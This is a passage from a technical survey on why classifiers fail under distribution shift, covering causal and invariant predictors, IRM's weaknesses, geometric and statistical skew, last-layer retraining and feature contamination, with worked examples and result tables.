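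The minimax argument applies here only if b can range widely enough. If b is unbounded, any weight on X₂ makes the worst-case error infinite. If b is bounded but could be zero, X₂ might be pure noise, so no predictor can guarantee an error below 1. But if a developer knows that b will stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 guarantees an error of at most 0.875, so the causal predictor is no longer the minimax choice.

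Few developers care only about the worst case. If b varies between environments with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is 0.5 + s²/2, so the causal predictor has lower average error only if s exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for predictors trained on pooled data. The stable predictor does at least as well on average when the strength of the effect varies around zero, but if it varies around another value, this holds only if the variance is large enough.

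Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with the same causal graph but change the noise instead of b. When X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10, the best weights are 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect. When both variances are 20, the best weights are 1/21 and 20/21. Standard training then relies almost entirely on the effect, because the effect predicts Y more precisely than the cause does.

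### When the premises fail

Things other than b can also change after training. The table gives both predictors' squared errors when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| What changes | Error of X₁ | Error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| The effect vanishes (b = 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| The effect reverses (b = −1) | 1 | 3.5 |
| X₁ varies more (variance 10) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrecorded causes raise Y by 2 on average | 5 | 1.5 |
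| X₁ influences Y twice as strongly | 2 | 0.75 |

The causal predictor performs better only when the link from Y to X₂ breaks. If X₁ is spread more widely, the premises still hold but the causal predictor performs worse, because its guarantee applies to the worst environment in the set, which this is not.

The noise in Y stands for every unrecorded cause of Y. When those causes change, X₂ reflects the change because it responds to Y, but X₁ does not. An unrecorded cause can also influence a recorded one. Butler and colleagues note that age, occupational hazards and socio-economic status confound the relation between smoking and lung cancer. In a population where smokers no longer tended to have more hazardous jobs, smoking would predict lung cancer less well, even if tobacco did as much harm as before.

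The recorded value of a cause may also be inaccurate. Butler and colleagues describe a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used with self-reported figures. In the worked example, adding measurement error of variance 1 to X₁ doubles the causal predictor's error to 2 but raises the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 only to 0.75.

A model trained on old labels goes wrong when the mechanism that assigns them changes, even if it uses the true causes of illness. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, the definition of sepsis shifted from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient could get a different label. Butler and colleagues also point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

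Training data cannot rule out such a change. According to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the assumption that the relation holds in the test environment is strong and untestable, but they believe that no interesting guarantee is possible without something like it. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about invariance across all environments, which nobody can verify without seeing them all.

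Some shifts are not interventions, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives selection as an example. Suppose a hospital in the worked example admits only people with Y above 0. Among admitted patients with X₁ = 0, the average Y is about 0.8, while among all people with X₁ = 0 it is 0. A model trained on the hospital's records would overestimate the damage in everyone else, although smoking affects both groups the same way.

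These failures are a reason to look for features that are stable under the expected shifts, whether or not they are causal. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test every subset of features for stability across the training environments and keep the stable subset with the lowest validation error, even if it includes effects of the label. When the training environments are identical, their method keeps all the features, whereas the invariant prediction method of Peters and colleagues would keep none. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) instead compares stable subsets by their estimated worst-case error.

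### Anticausal tasks

The argument is weakest for diagnosis from symptoms. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that if the label causes every input, the set of observed causes is empty. A predictor that uses only causes of the label then has no inputs, so it gives every patient the same diagnosis.

In the worked example, a developer who sees only X₂ would have to predict 0 every time to avoid using it, with an error of 2. The best predictor from X₂ in training is (2/3)X₂, with an error of 2/3. Its error stays below the constant's unless b falls below about 0.18 or rises above about 2.82. The constant's error can also grow after a shift, for example if a disease becomes more common.

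Features that are effects of the label can be perfectly stable across environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which the label generates all the features. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, because the mechanism producing them never changes, while the distribution of the others varies. Since the label is also equally common everywhere, the stable features predict it equally well in every environment.

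A stable predictor sometimes needs both a cause and an effect of the label. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies traits such as age or body mass index, which can influence both a disease and the test used to detect it. In one simulation, a high test result indicated disease in people without the trait, and a low result indicated disease in people with it. In the training data, 40% of patients had the trait.

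A predictor given only the test result did worse than chance once more than 80% of patients had the trait, while one given both the test result and the trait stayed as accurate as possible throughout. But whether to include the trait depends on the causal graph. In another simulation, where the trait and the disease were linked only through a common cause, adding the trait could make the predictor less robust.

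### Invariant risk minimisation

Nobody can list the causes of a label among the pixels of a photograph. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Coloured MNIST, therefore looks for stable relations across several training environments. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. It then solves

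min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), such that w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

The notation w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The sum rewards accuracy, and the condition rules out any representation for which retraining w on a single environment would improve the result in that environment. A representation that includes the pasture behind the cows violates the condition if the share of cows on pasture differs between environments.

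The exact problem is hard to solve, since each condition contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero if scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets how much weight this condition gets relative to accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, the method raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%.

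The worked example shows how it can go wrong. Let b be 1 in one training environment and 0.5 in another. The best predictor from X₂ alone is (2/3)X₂ in both, so the effect X₂ meets IRM's condition. This predictor's errors are 2/3 and 4/3, which average 1, the same as the causal predictor's. If b then becomes −1, its error rises to 6. A third training environment with any other value of b would have ruled this predictor out.

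Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a model where the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM reliably isolates the stable features only when there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features meets IRM's invariance condition and has a lower training loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM selects it. The backgrounds of photographs vary in many ways, and few datasets have that many environments.

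Non-linear models allow a worse failure. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all features on other inputs. In high dimensions it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, so its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like a predictor trained in the standard way, and if the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. This proves that a predictor with such a small penalty can fail this way, but not that gradient descent would find it.

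Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it tests stability by checking only a single scaling factor. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In one version, the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while the colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. They calculated the solutions exactly, so the results are not due to small samples.

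| Predictor | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Exact IRM | 0.18 |
| Standard training | 0.28 |
| IRM with a single scaling factor | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The first three predictors all follow the digit, so they give the same yes-or-no answers. They differ in how much colour changes their confidence, and the approximate version of IRM relies on colour even more than standard training does. Kamath and colleagues show that exact IRM has problems too. When several predictors are truly invariant, it selects the one with the lowest training loss, which may do worse than another in new environments.

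### Choosing the wrong invariance

IRM's requirement suits features that are causes of the label. The requirement suited to effects of the label is that the features have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same label, as the symptom did at the two hospitals. In the worked example, suppose that only the spread of X₁ differs between environments. Taken singly, X₁ meets IRM's requirement and X₂ does not. Only X₂ meets the requirement for effects, because among cases with the same Y, the distribution of X₁ now differs between environments while that of X₂ stays the same.

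Behnam and Wang try to avoid choosing in advance. Their method, structure-agnostic causal representation learning (SaCRL), considers these two requirements and a third, that the features have the same distribution everywhere regardless of the label. During training, it measures how badly the features violate each requirement and puts most weight on the one with the smallest violation. It identified the true causal structure in at least 95% of runs on synthetic data with 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data simulated from published causal networks.

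The evidence that a wrong choice harms accuracy is weaker. Behnam and Wang treat Coloured MNIST as anticausal and report these accuracies on test data with reversed colours:

| Method | Requirement | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SaCRL | Chosen during training | 45.2% |
| Standard training | None | 27.2% |
| IRM | Suited to causes | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | Suited to effects | 10.3% |

Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's low score to the method enforcing the wrong requirement. But the standard deviation over five runs was 11 points for standard training and 13 for IRM, so the gap between their scores means little. CIRCE, which enforces the supposedly correct requirement, did worst. SaCRL scored below the 50% expected from guessing, even though they used test accuracy to choose its settings. Arjovsky and colleagues had also noted that either requirement could in principle solve this task, since neither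 the digit shapes nor the label frequencies change.

SaCRL also beat standard training by two to four percentage points on three image datasets when both used a frozen, pretrained network. It lost this advantage on the one split where Behnam and Wang trained that network as well, scoring 95.0% against 95.1% for standard training.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it adapts well to changes in its environment. Their agent observes some variables and makes a decision that does not affect its subject, as a diagnosis does not change which disease a patient has. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent exactly what the change was, and the agent may adopt a new decision rule. The changes can apply to any variable in the environment. They include fixing the variable at some value, adding a constant to it, swapping its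 values if it has two, and random mixtures of such changes.

The theorem states that, for almost all environments, an agent that picks the best rule after every such change must have learned a causal model. More precisely, its rules together determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence its score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the rules determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good rules.

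A simple case shows how the proof works. An agent must guess whether people are ill without any information about them, and gets a point for each correct guess. Someone then makes a randomly chosen share of the population ill. The agent switches its guess from "healthy" to "ill" when this share passes 37.5%. At that point half of the population must be ill, so 20% were ill to begin with, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. In their proof, Richens and Everitt find many such switching points, under interventions on different variables, and use them to recover the whole model.

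The theorem concerns knowledge of causes and does not imply that a classifier should use only causal features. In Richens and Everitt's classification example, the label causes the features, and the agent predicts the label from them. They also describe a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment. The doctor still uses symptoms, but has to know how the treatment alters them.

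An ordinary classifier also differs from this agent in that it applies one fixed rule and receives no description of the shift. If its only input is a two-valued feature and someone swaps the values, the best rule reverses, so no fixed rule can be near-optimal both before and after the swap. A classifier that performs well at a dozen new hospitals meets a far weaker condition. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not cover that case.

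The theorem also does not explain particular failures. It implies that a classifier without an accurate causal model must do badly under some intervention in the set, but the shift that occurred may be a different one.

The joint distribution of features and labels in a single environment generally does not determine which causes which, as with the storks and the birth rate. The result therefore implies that no algorithm trained on one environment can guarantee good adaptation to all of these shifts without further assumptions or data.

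### Is causal structure necessary?

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes the stronger claim that any algorithm with out-of-distribution guarantees must encode causal structure. He divides features into causally invariant ones and spurious ones specific to an environment, and his theorem states that any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a higher worst-case error than the best predictor that uses only causal features.

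The worked example contradicts this. Let b range from 0.5 to 1.5. The relation between X₂ and Y then differs between environments, which makes X₂ spurious in Fokoué's sense. Yet the error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 never exceeds 0.875, while the causal predictor's error is always 1. The mistake in the proof is the assumption that a feature must do harm overall if its relation to the label changes. Such a feature may still add more information than it takes away.

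The proof also assumes that an invariant feature is "hence causal". The barometer and the stable effects in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model are counterexamples. If "causal" just means "invariant", the claim that reliable prediction needs causal features is nearly a tautology.

Fokoué's first simulation contains another counterexample. The label is Y = 2U + Z + noise, and the feature described as causal is U plus separate noise. Changing this feature would not change the label, because it does not appear in the equation for Y. Like the barometer, it measures a cause, and it remains predictive because its link to U never changes. In the same simulation, reversing a spurious feature raised the error of standard training to about 18 times its training level, while the causal predictor's error hardly rose. But the causal predictor also received Z, a real cause of the label that standard training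 did not get, so the sizes of their errors are not comparable.

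## Why trained classifiers fail when a reliable feature is available

In Coloured MNIST, using colour improves training accuracy because the digits' shapes predict the label only 75% of the time. But networks also use spurious features when a core feature predicts the label perfectly, and they make more mistakes when the spurious features change. For example, they use the background in pictures of cows even if a cow's shape is enough to label every training image correctly.

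Nagarajan and colleagues studied why classifiers fail when a reliable feature is available, using tasks they made as easy as possible. The core feature predicts the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every environment. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, such as grass and sand, and is independent of the core feature among examples with the same label. The classifier receives the two features as separate inputs, so it does not have to learn to separate them.

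A small example shows why failure in such a task is puzzling. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let the core feature c equal y, and let the ground g be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In a version from a talk by Nagarajan and colleagues, the training set has 45 cows on grass and 5 on sand, and 45 camels on sand and 5 on grass. A linear classifier with weights u and v computes the score u·c + v·g and predicts "cow" if the score is positive.

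The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction:

minimise u² + v², such that y·(u·c + v·g) ≥ 1 for every example.

The solution is u = 1 and v = 0, so the classifier doesn't use the ground, although the ground matches the label in 90% of the pictures. Gradient descent with the usual loss functions approaches the same solution if it runs for long enough, so in theory trained classifiers shouldn't use the ground either. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why they do.

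### Geometric skew

Some real animals are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that one animal in 50 is half hidden by a bush, so that its core feature is only 0.25y. The 90 pictures with the usual ground will contain about two half-hidden animals. In about four out of five training sets, the ten pictures with the unusual ground will contain none. Consider one of those training sets.

A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of u = 4 on it to give a hidden cow, whose core feature is 0.25, a score of 1. If it also uses the ground, with weight v, then u = 1.6 and v = 0.6 are enough. A hidden cow on grass scores 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.6 = 1, and a fully visible cow on sand scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The weight vector has a length of about 1.7 instead of 4, and no shorter vector gives every training example a margin of 1, so this is the max-margin classifier. But a hidden cow on sand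 scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. With the core feature alone, fitting all the data takes larger weights than fitting only the minority, which here means the pictures with the unusual ground. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all the data, which is 1/4 in the example. They prove that in their easy tasks the max-margin classifier's weight on the spurious feature satisfies

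1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1.

If the minority is almost as hard to fit as the whole set, r is close to 1 and v must be close to 0. As the minority shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on v approaches 1. Changing the ground lowers a score by 2v, so when v is near 1, the change can turn a score of 1 into about −1.

The theorem relies on the observation that larger training sets need larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues checked but did not explain. It held for linear classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The weights of neural networks also moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, such as animals behind a bush.

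They also tested the idea on survey data about obesity, which includes each person's height, weight and habits. They selected a training set in which using public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The max-margin classifier scored 99.5% on test cases where the match held and 57.2% on those where it did not. A max-margin classifier trained on the data before this selection got every test case right.

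### Statistical skew

Without the hidden animals, the max-margin classifier ignores the ground, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. Let p be the share of training pictures with the usual ground. Nagarajan and colleagues solve this case exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−y·score), with both weights starting at zero and very small steps. After training time t,

u + v = ln(1 + 2pt) and u − v = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

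The score is u + v on pictures with the usual ground and u − v on the others. Both scores grow with the logarithm of time, but the first is larger because more pictures have the usual ground. The table gives the ratio v/u, which measures how much the classifier relies on the ground relative to the core feature.

| Training time t | v/u if 60% of pictures have the usual ground | v/u if 90% do |
|---|---|---|
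| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Early in training, all examples have about the same loss, so each affects the weights about equally and the majority determines the direction of the updates. This gives the ground a positive weight. Later, both the losses and the steps are small. The weight on the ground never falls, and with p = 0.9 it levels off at about 1.1. Its ratio to the weight on the core feature shrinks only because the core feature's weight keeps growing, and halving that ratio requires roughly squaring the training time.

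This classifier still gets all four kinds of picture right, because u is always larger than v. It makes mistakes if the spurious feature becomes stronger than in training or the core feature becomes weaker. At t = 100 and p = 0.9, for example, it misclassifies a cow on sand if the sand is about four times as vivid as in training.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a control dataset that paired each image with every value of the spurious feature. They then duplicated the examples in which the feature matched the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplication changes how often the network trains on an example but adds no harder examples, so it does not change the geometry of the data. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature.

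### Coloured lines and tinted pets

In their main test on photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues drew lines through CIFAR-10 pictures in ten colour patterns, one for each class. In training, half of the pictures had their class's pattern and the rest had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet, a common type of image network, scored 84.6% on data like the training data and 72.5% on test data without the correlation between pattern and class. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to geometric skew. But within each class, the right pattern was also about nine times as common as any other, so the data had a statistical skew as well, and the result does not show how much each contributed.

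A second experiment produced a larger drop in accuracy, even though colour was not correlated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish. When all the test pictures were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points or more.

Each picture appears in both the blue and green channels, at 95% of its original brightness in one and 5% in the other. The sum of the two channels is the same for both tints, so the tint would not affect a classifier that used the sum. The difference, blue minus green, is a positive image of the animal in bluish pictures and a negative image in greenish ones. The proposed explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the network learned to recognise cats partly from this difference, so greenish pictures misled it. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training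 pictures were greenish.

The useful but unstable feature here is a pattern in the difference between channels. Checking whether cats were bluer than dogs would not reveal it. The animal causes the pattern, so the feature is not strictly spurious.

In a third experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 27 percentage points. When they erased the photograph from that channel and left only the line, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy. The network had evidently used the channel to recognise objects, and the brighter line interfered with that. Because the line and the photograph shared a channel, the experiment breaks the condition that the classifier receives the core and spurious features separately.

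### Badly weighted features

A network that relies on the background may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested these two explanations on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water and land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures have a background that doesn't match the bird. Researchers using such data usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

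Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of a bird image dataset with different shares of unusual backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training pictures with the usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
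| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well, but the background often affected their scores more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's scores were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

This suggests a repair that takes little compute. The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers below, much like a linear probe. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one, trained on a small dataset in which each combination of label and spurious feature was equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They applied this method to Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments. In CelebA the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MNLI contradictions often contain negation words. In CivilComments the task is to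 find toxic comments, which may mention groups such as Muslims or women.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because it counts each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature helps.

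The networks in these four tests had already been trained on large general datasets and may have learned the core features from them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on Dominoes, which are pictures made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half shows something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half is the core feature and always matches the label.

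When the digit in the top half of each training image matched the label every time, as the bottom half did, the networks used only the top digit and scored 0% on the worst group. This is an extreme case of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simpler of two predictive features. No training example showed that the top digit was the wrong feature to use. A new last layer could still recover the core feature, the bottom half, with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of cases, recovery was nearly as good as training without that digit, even for cars and trucks.

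Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data come from the training set and have the same group imbalance, which suggested that the procedure itself might help. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested one possible explanation, that the features of training examples collapse onto a class average dominated by the majority group while the features of held-out examples stay spread out. They found little sign of collapse over a normal length of training. Retraining brought no improvement when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but large improvements when the balance was better. Some methods that don't use group labels improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

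Last-layer retraining also has side effects. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant pictures for retraining and testing.

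| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The original network recognised malignant lesions at least as well with a patch as without one, so patches do not explain its low accuracy on cancer. This was more likely because benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. Retraining on balanced data would correct this by making the classifier more likely to predict "malignant", which would also explain the new errors on benign lesions. After retraining, the network was more accurate on images with patches than on those without in both classes. The new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

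Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the layer below the last. Some responded only to lesions and some only to patches, but others responded to the lesion unless a patch was present, and then responded to the patch instead. A new last layer can change the weight given to such a neuron's output, but it can't separate the neuron's response to lesions from its response to patches.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much this mixing matters, using Dominoes pictures with a CIFAR-10 photograph as the core half. They replaced the core half with that of another picture and recorded how far the network's output moved, then did the same with the spurious half. Their measure is the average share of the core half in the total movement:

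𝔼[ E_core / (E_core + E_spurious) ] × 100%.

| Network | Share due to the core half |
|---|---|
| Trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Last layer and pooling retrained | 95.2% |

The pooling step, just before the last layer, averages each feature over all positions in the picture. Before pooling, individual positions mostly responded to one half of the picture or the other, and averaging mixed the two. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a weighted one that the network learned from balanced data, which removed nearly all of the extra reliance on the digit. This method suits Dominoes because the two features never overlap, whereas ink drawn across a lesion would be harder to separate from the lesion.

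All of these repairs use balanced data, so somebody has to know which spurious feature to balance. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not capture all the spurious correlations in them. The method in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses no group labels. It finds held-out examples where the network gave the right answer a low probability, identifies a few directions along which the features of these examples vary most, and corrects the output only along those directions. Compared with standard training, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points on intensive-care records and by 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients. The difficult groups are patients who are rare in these datasets, so the results are evidence that small corrections to the last layer help,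 but not that a spurious feature caused the errors.

Bad weighting doesn't explain every preference. When a picture's shape and texture indicated different objects, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures, but a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%.

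### Feature contamination

In the explanations so far, some harmful feature helps to predict the label in training, apart from the line that Nagarajan and colleagues added to every picture. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, prove that networks can also pick up features that have no correlation with the label at all. Each input in their model is a sum of features:

x = Σ over core features of y·zⱼ·mⱼ + Σ over background features of zⱼ·mⱼ.

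The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each mⱼ is a direction in the input, at right angles to all the others, and each zⱼ is an independent random strength between 0 and 1. The label sets the sign of the core features, so they predict it perfectly. The background features have the same distribution in both classes. At test time the core features are unchanged, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0. For example, the training pictures might be taken by day and the test pictures by night, with as many cows as camels in each.

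The network has one hidden layer:

h(x) = Σₖ aₖ · max(0, wₖ·x).

Each neuron k computes a sum of the input weighted by wₖ and outputs zero if the sum is negative. Its output weight aₖ has a random sign and stays fixed, while gradient descent adjusts wₖ.

If a neuron has a positive output weight and the label +1 means "cow", each cow picture that activates the neuron adds a small multiple of itself to the input weights wₖ, and each camel picture that activates it subtracts a small multiple of itself. The core features have opposite signs in cow and camel pictures, so both changes push the core part of wₖ in the same direction. The changes to the background part oppose each other, and they would cancel out if cows and camels activated the neuron equally often.

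But they don't. Some neurons happen to respond slightly more to cows at the start. Training on the core features strengthens this tendency until nearly all cows activate such a neuron and almost no camels do. Camel pictures then subtract hardly anything, and the background from the cow pictures accumulates in the weights. Suppose that the background has an average strength of 0.5, and that 90% of cows and 10% of camels activate the neuron, whatever the background. The average change to the background weight is proportional to

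½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2.

In a linear network, neurons pass on negative sums as well as positive ones, so every picture contributes and the contributions cancel (½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0). Zhang and colleagues prove that background weights stay close to zero in linear networks, while in networks with silent neurons they grow to about the same order of magnitude as the core weights. This happens even with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights during training.

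The background strengthens each neuron's response to its own class during training, but weakens that response when the background changes sign. If a cow neuron receives 1 from the core features and 0.8 from the background in training, its response to a cow falls from 1.8 to 0.2 after the change, and a stronger background would reduce it to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss becomes very small while the loss after the shift stays substantial. Their theorem does not establish how many answers become wrong, since the loss also rises when a classifier gives the right answer with less confidence.

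The evidence from real networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that training makes neurons in deep image networks respond to fewer classes, as the theory requires, and that this selectivity drops on shifted data. When they padded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels unrelated to the class, visualisations of the trained network's features changed colour. Heatmaps showed less weight on the main object after a shift, though heatmaps can mislead, as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks. These observations are consistent with contamination, but a network that relied on spurious features could also respond more weakly to an object in an unfamiliar setting.

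### The distillation experiment

Zhang and colleagues argue separately that spurious correlations cannot account for a large part of the failure on real data. They started from six teacher networks, including versions of CLIP, an OpenAI image model that was trained on many captioned pictures and copes unusually well with distribution shifts. For each teacher, they trained a student network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's representation of each training picture, meaning the list of numbers the teacher computes from it. They then trained a linear probe on each network's representation and tested teacher and student on eight datasets with distribution shifts, five of them based on ImageNet.

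They measured success by effective robustness, which is how much better a network does on shifted data than standard networks with the same accuracy on ordinary data. For example, if standard networks with 75% accuracy on ordinary data typically score 40% on shifted data, a network that also gets 75% on ordinary data but scores 55% on shifted data has an effective robustness of 15 points.

The students did about as well as their teachers on ordinary data, but on the ImageNet-based sets they closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard networks and the teachers. They did even worse on wildlife-camera pictures and on DomainNet, which includes drawings and other styles of picture. Having good representations to copy was therefore not enough to make the students generalise like their teachers.

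Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the remaining gap, because any spurious features in the teacher's representation are also in the student's copy and should hurt both about equally.

This holds for the step from the representation to the label but not for the step from the picture to the representation. The student matches the teacher only on the training pictures. Suppose one number in the teacher's representation tracks the shape of a cow. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the student can approximate that number partly by detecting grass. The two networks then agree on ordinary pictures but disagree about a cow on a beach, because only the student's version of the number depends on grass, a spurious feature.

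A shortcut of this kind would have to work for many numbers at once, so it is harder to find than a shortcut for a single label. That may be why copying closed half of the gap. But the student is trained on a far narrower range of pictures than the teacher was, which leaves it poorly prepared for sketches and unusual camera angles. Zhang and colleagues respond to a related objection, that CLIP's training data may have included the test pictures, by citing a study in which CLIP stayed robust after similar pictures were removed from that data, but this does not make up for the student's narrower training.

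The experiment therefore shows that good targets are not sufficient, but not that contamination is the cause. Training students on the same number of pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds would help test this. If the gap closed, correlations between background and object would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same even though the students had seen every kind of background, other explanations would be more likely.

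### Telling the mechanisms apart

When a classifier fails after a distribution shift, a developer who can retrain it and edit its data can test for each mechanism. The table assumes the developer has a particular feature in mind, such as the background.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The core feature is not predictive enough | Train without the suspected feature | Accuracy on ordinary data falls |
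| The network did not learn the core feature, or mixed it with the suspected one | Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The worst group still does badly |
| Statistical skew | Duplicate the minority examples and train again | The network relies less on the feature |
| Geometric skew | Require a larger margin on the minority examples | The network relies less on the feature, where duplication had not helped |
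| Feature contamination | Make the feature independent of the label in training, then shift it for all classes | Accuracy still falls, in every class |

The tests for the two skews follow from remedies that Nagarajan and colleagues propose. Duplicating a picture does not change the max-margin classifier, because it depends on which examples exist, not on how many copies there are. In the example with the hidden animals, requiring a score of 4 instead of 1 on the pictures with the unusual ground gives u = 4 and v = 0, so the classifier no longer uses the ground. Neither test is conclusive in a deep network. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that networks can overfit duplicated examples, and that adjusting the margins may not remove statistical skew in limited training time.

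The pattern of errors can also help distinguish reliance on an unstable feature from contamination. If a classifier uses sand as evidence for "camel", moving all the animals onto sand makes it miss more cows but fewer camels, whereas contamination weakens its response to both. The tinted cats and dogs are harder to diagnose because a green tint can harm both classes even when the cause is an unstable feature that predicts the label in training. Adding more greenish pictures to the training set helps, but it should also reduce contamination by the tint, so the improvement does not show which explanation is correct.

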